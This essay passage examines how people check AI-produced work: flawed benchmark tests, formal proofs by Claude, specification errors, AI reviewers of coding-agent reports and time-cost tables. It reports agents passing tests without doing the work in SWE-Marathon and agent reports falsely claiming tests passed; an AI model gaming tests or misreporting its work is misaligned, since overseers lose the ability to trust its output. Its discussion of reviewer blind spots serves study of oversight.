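A test can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may fail a different solution that is just as valid. Bhati cites an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that a leading model couldn't solve consistently. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the problem description had serious flaws. The share in the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI chose tasks the model struggled with. METR found only one such case among the 27 problems where its maintainers reviewed changes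 that had failed.

Agents can write tests too, but their tests may not be much use. Bhati describes a study in which agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved. Many of those tests displayed what the code was doing without checking that it was right. Meta got more from its test-writing tool by filtering the output automatically. In one evaluation, 57% of the generated tests passed reliably and only 25% covered code that existing tests had missed. But in later trials, engineers accepted 73% of the tool's recommendations.

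An agent may also pass a test without doing the work. In SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long programming tasks, researchers saw this kind of cheating in 13.8% of runs.

### Machine-checked proofs

A formal proof can show by logic that a program has a certain property for every input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. A proof checker confirms each step of the proof. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann forecasts that AI will bring such proofs into ordinary software development. He argues that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the proof checker will reject it and the model can try again. He would prefer AI-written code with a proof to code written by hand.

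Proofs about software used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most programs. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with a company called Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, the researchers automatically converted these tests into statements to prove, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

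The proofs run to about 180 million lines. Reading them at one line a second would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years, but nobody has to, because the proof checker verifies them. In this case, computing power lowered the cost of checking, contrary to the assumption in Catalini and colleagues' model.

A person still has to decide whether the proof is about the right thing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantees apply to 239 entry points in the libraries, in a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system. They show only that the programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A compression library that turned every file into an empty one could still meet that standard.

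Many serious faults are of this kind. A logic bug breaks a rule that the software should follow but that its developers may never have written down, such as a rule that one customer can't open another's account. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that these bugs rarely cause the failures that automatic tools look for.

If an AI model writes down the missing rules, someone has to check those rules too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to translate into formal language the deliberately false statement that if 3 to the power x is 5, then 3 to the power (x + 2) is 51. (The right answer is 45.) The model's version required x to be a whole number. No whole number makes the first part true, so the translated statement could be proved, and a proof checker would have accepted the proof.

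Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they stand to gain if experts are still needed, but they also cite independent measurements. In one study, an agent produced formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. The software accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the originals. In another, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written descriptions of what programs should do.

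How much a person still has to check depends on how long the formal statement is and who wrote it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines. Mathematicians had needed months to verify the original 129-page proof. The theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians had already put a formal version in a standard library. Anthropic used a program to confirm that Claude had proved exactly that statement.

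One definition of correctness can sometimes cover many tasks. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes translating proofs from one formal language to another. Every translation must match its original, so people define that requirement only once. The company reports a 350-fold speedup over manual verification, but that figure is probably a poor guide to work where each task needs its own definition of success. Our official, for example, can't state in formal language what makes a briefing on waiting times complete.

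### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer doesn't need a formal statement, so it can check both briefings and programs. Its usefulness depends mainly on how many faults it catches and how often it raises false alarms.

Gong and Chen (2026), in *Reading Decisions Before Spans*, tested a small AI model on 2,015 reports by coding agents. The model compared each report with evidence such as the record of the agent's actions. For example, it should have flagged a report that all tests had passed if the record showed two failures. It caught 788 of the 1,014 faulty reports, or 78%, and wrongly flagged 87 of the 1,001 sound ones, or 9%. The fastest version checked all the reports in 68 seconds on one chip, excluding the time to load the model and prepare the data.

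Half of the reports in this test were faulty, far more than most offices would see, so the table applies the same detection and false-alarm rates to drafts with a 5% error rate. As in the earlier example, a person takes 15 minutes to check a draft and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error takes 600 minutes to fix.

| Which drafts a person checks | Minutes per draft, including rework | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts |
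|---|---|---|
| All of them | 21.0 | 10 |
| Only those the AI reviewer flags | 13.2 | 19 |
| None | 30.0 | 50 |

The AI reviewer reduces total time by more than a third, because the person reads only about 121 of every 1,000 drafts. But nearly twice as many errors are missed. If each missed error took more than about 25 hours to fix, having the person check every draft would take less time overall. An AI reviewer is therefore most useful for common mistakes that are quick to fix, and least useful for rare ones that take so long to fix that they can cancel out the time everyone else saves.

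The table also assumes that the AI reviewer is equally good at catching every author's mistakes. If the same model wrote the draft, or one trained on similar data did, the reviewer may miss the same faults the author missed. Bhati asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. Three leading models in CRM-Agent-Bench failed the same task far more often than chance would predict. If shared blind spots cut the detection rate in the table from 78% to 50%, the average time would rise to 19.6 minutes, eliminating most of the benefit.

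Catalini and colleagues' warning about false confidence refers to this danger. In their model, AI checking makes the share of verified work look stable while more of that work is wrong. They assume this effect is large but don't measure it. It should be smaller when the AI reviewer can compare the draft with separate evidence, as Gong and Chen's could, than when it has to rely on its own knowledge. For a code change, that evidence could include security scans and tests written by people. Bhati recommends requiring more of this evidence for riskier changes.

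### Source links and smaller pieces

Checking also gets quicker when the tool shows where its answer came from. The best timing evidence comes from the law students in Los Angeles and the study by Irons and colleagues, where people worked faster when they could check answers against a few relevant passages. They still had to judge whether each passage supported the answer.

Users can also ask for the work in smaller pieces and check each one before going on. Bhati cites a Microsoft study in which 19 developers used an agent on 33 real software problems. They solved about half, and those who worked with the agent step by step did better than those who handed over the whole problem. Their greater success doesn't show that the step-by-step method took less time.

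Asking for work in smaller pieces can prevent a mistake from spreading, though it doesn't reduce the amount of reading. Say the official wants a ten-part report and takes five minutes to check each part. If a wrong figure in the second part affects the eight after it and she finds it only at the end, she has to spend 40 minutes checking those eight again. Asking for one part at a time would avoid this, but if each of the nine extra requests took her three minutes, they would add 27 minutes to every report. Working in pieces would save time only if such an error occurred in more than about two-thirds of her reports.

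### If errors become rare enough

These methods may matter less if tools stop making mistakes. In the earlier example, where a missed error takes ten hours to fix, a 15-minute check saves time only if more than about 3.1% of drafts contain errors. In Lijo's experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 simple accounting briefs without an error of its own. A tool with an error rate above about 2.1% would have had less than a 5% chance of doing this, so skipping the check on those briefs would probably save time.

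This argument is strong when the work is short and routine and the stakes are moderate. It is weaker if a missed error takes 100 hours to fix, because the threshold then falls to about 0.3%, and showing that a tool had reached it would take roughly 1,000 error-free briefs.

The usual reply is that people will give better tools longer and riskier tasks. If a tool becomes ten times as accurate but the official asks for 120 figures instead of 12, her draft is about as likely to contain an error as before. Each error may also do more harm. Frey points out that a chatbot's invented paragraph is an annoyance, while an agent that moves money or deletes a database can do real damage before anyone notices.

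Some evidence suggests that accuracy falls as tasks get longer. Bhati reports that in the first tests of SWE-Marathon, no combination of model and software succeeded on more than 30% of first attempts. At a 30% success rate, the tool saves time only if prompting and checking together take less than 30% as long as doing the task by hand, and a failed attempt at a long task can leave a lot to read.

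But longer tasks don't necessarily mean smaller savings. In the earlier example, the tool that succeeded 80% of the time saved an average of 33 minutes on a 60-minute task. If the task, the prompting and the checking all take ten times as long and the success rate stays the same, it saves an average of 330 minutes. The official would spend much more of her day checking and still get more done. People also don't have to delegate riskier work just because the tool has improved.

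### Testing the forecasts

Catalini and colleagues forecast that the share of work nobody checks will grow, and that hidden harm will build up as a result. At the software company that doubled its output, people reviewed a smaller share of the changes, which fits the first prediction. But an AI tool reviewed most of the company's changes, and in public open-source projects, the share of agents' accepted changes that no human had reviewed fell. The company's records showed no clear rise in escaped errors over the few months they covered, but this is only weak evidence against the second prediction, because hidden harm is by definition slow to appear.

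Frey's forecast is about many years of national statistics, so a few quarters of faster or slower growth won't confirm or refute it. Timing the same kinds of check as the tools change would be a more direct test. METR asked its maintainers how long each review had taken and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves. Repeating those two questions with each new generation of models would show whether checking is getting faster relative to doing the work.
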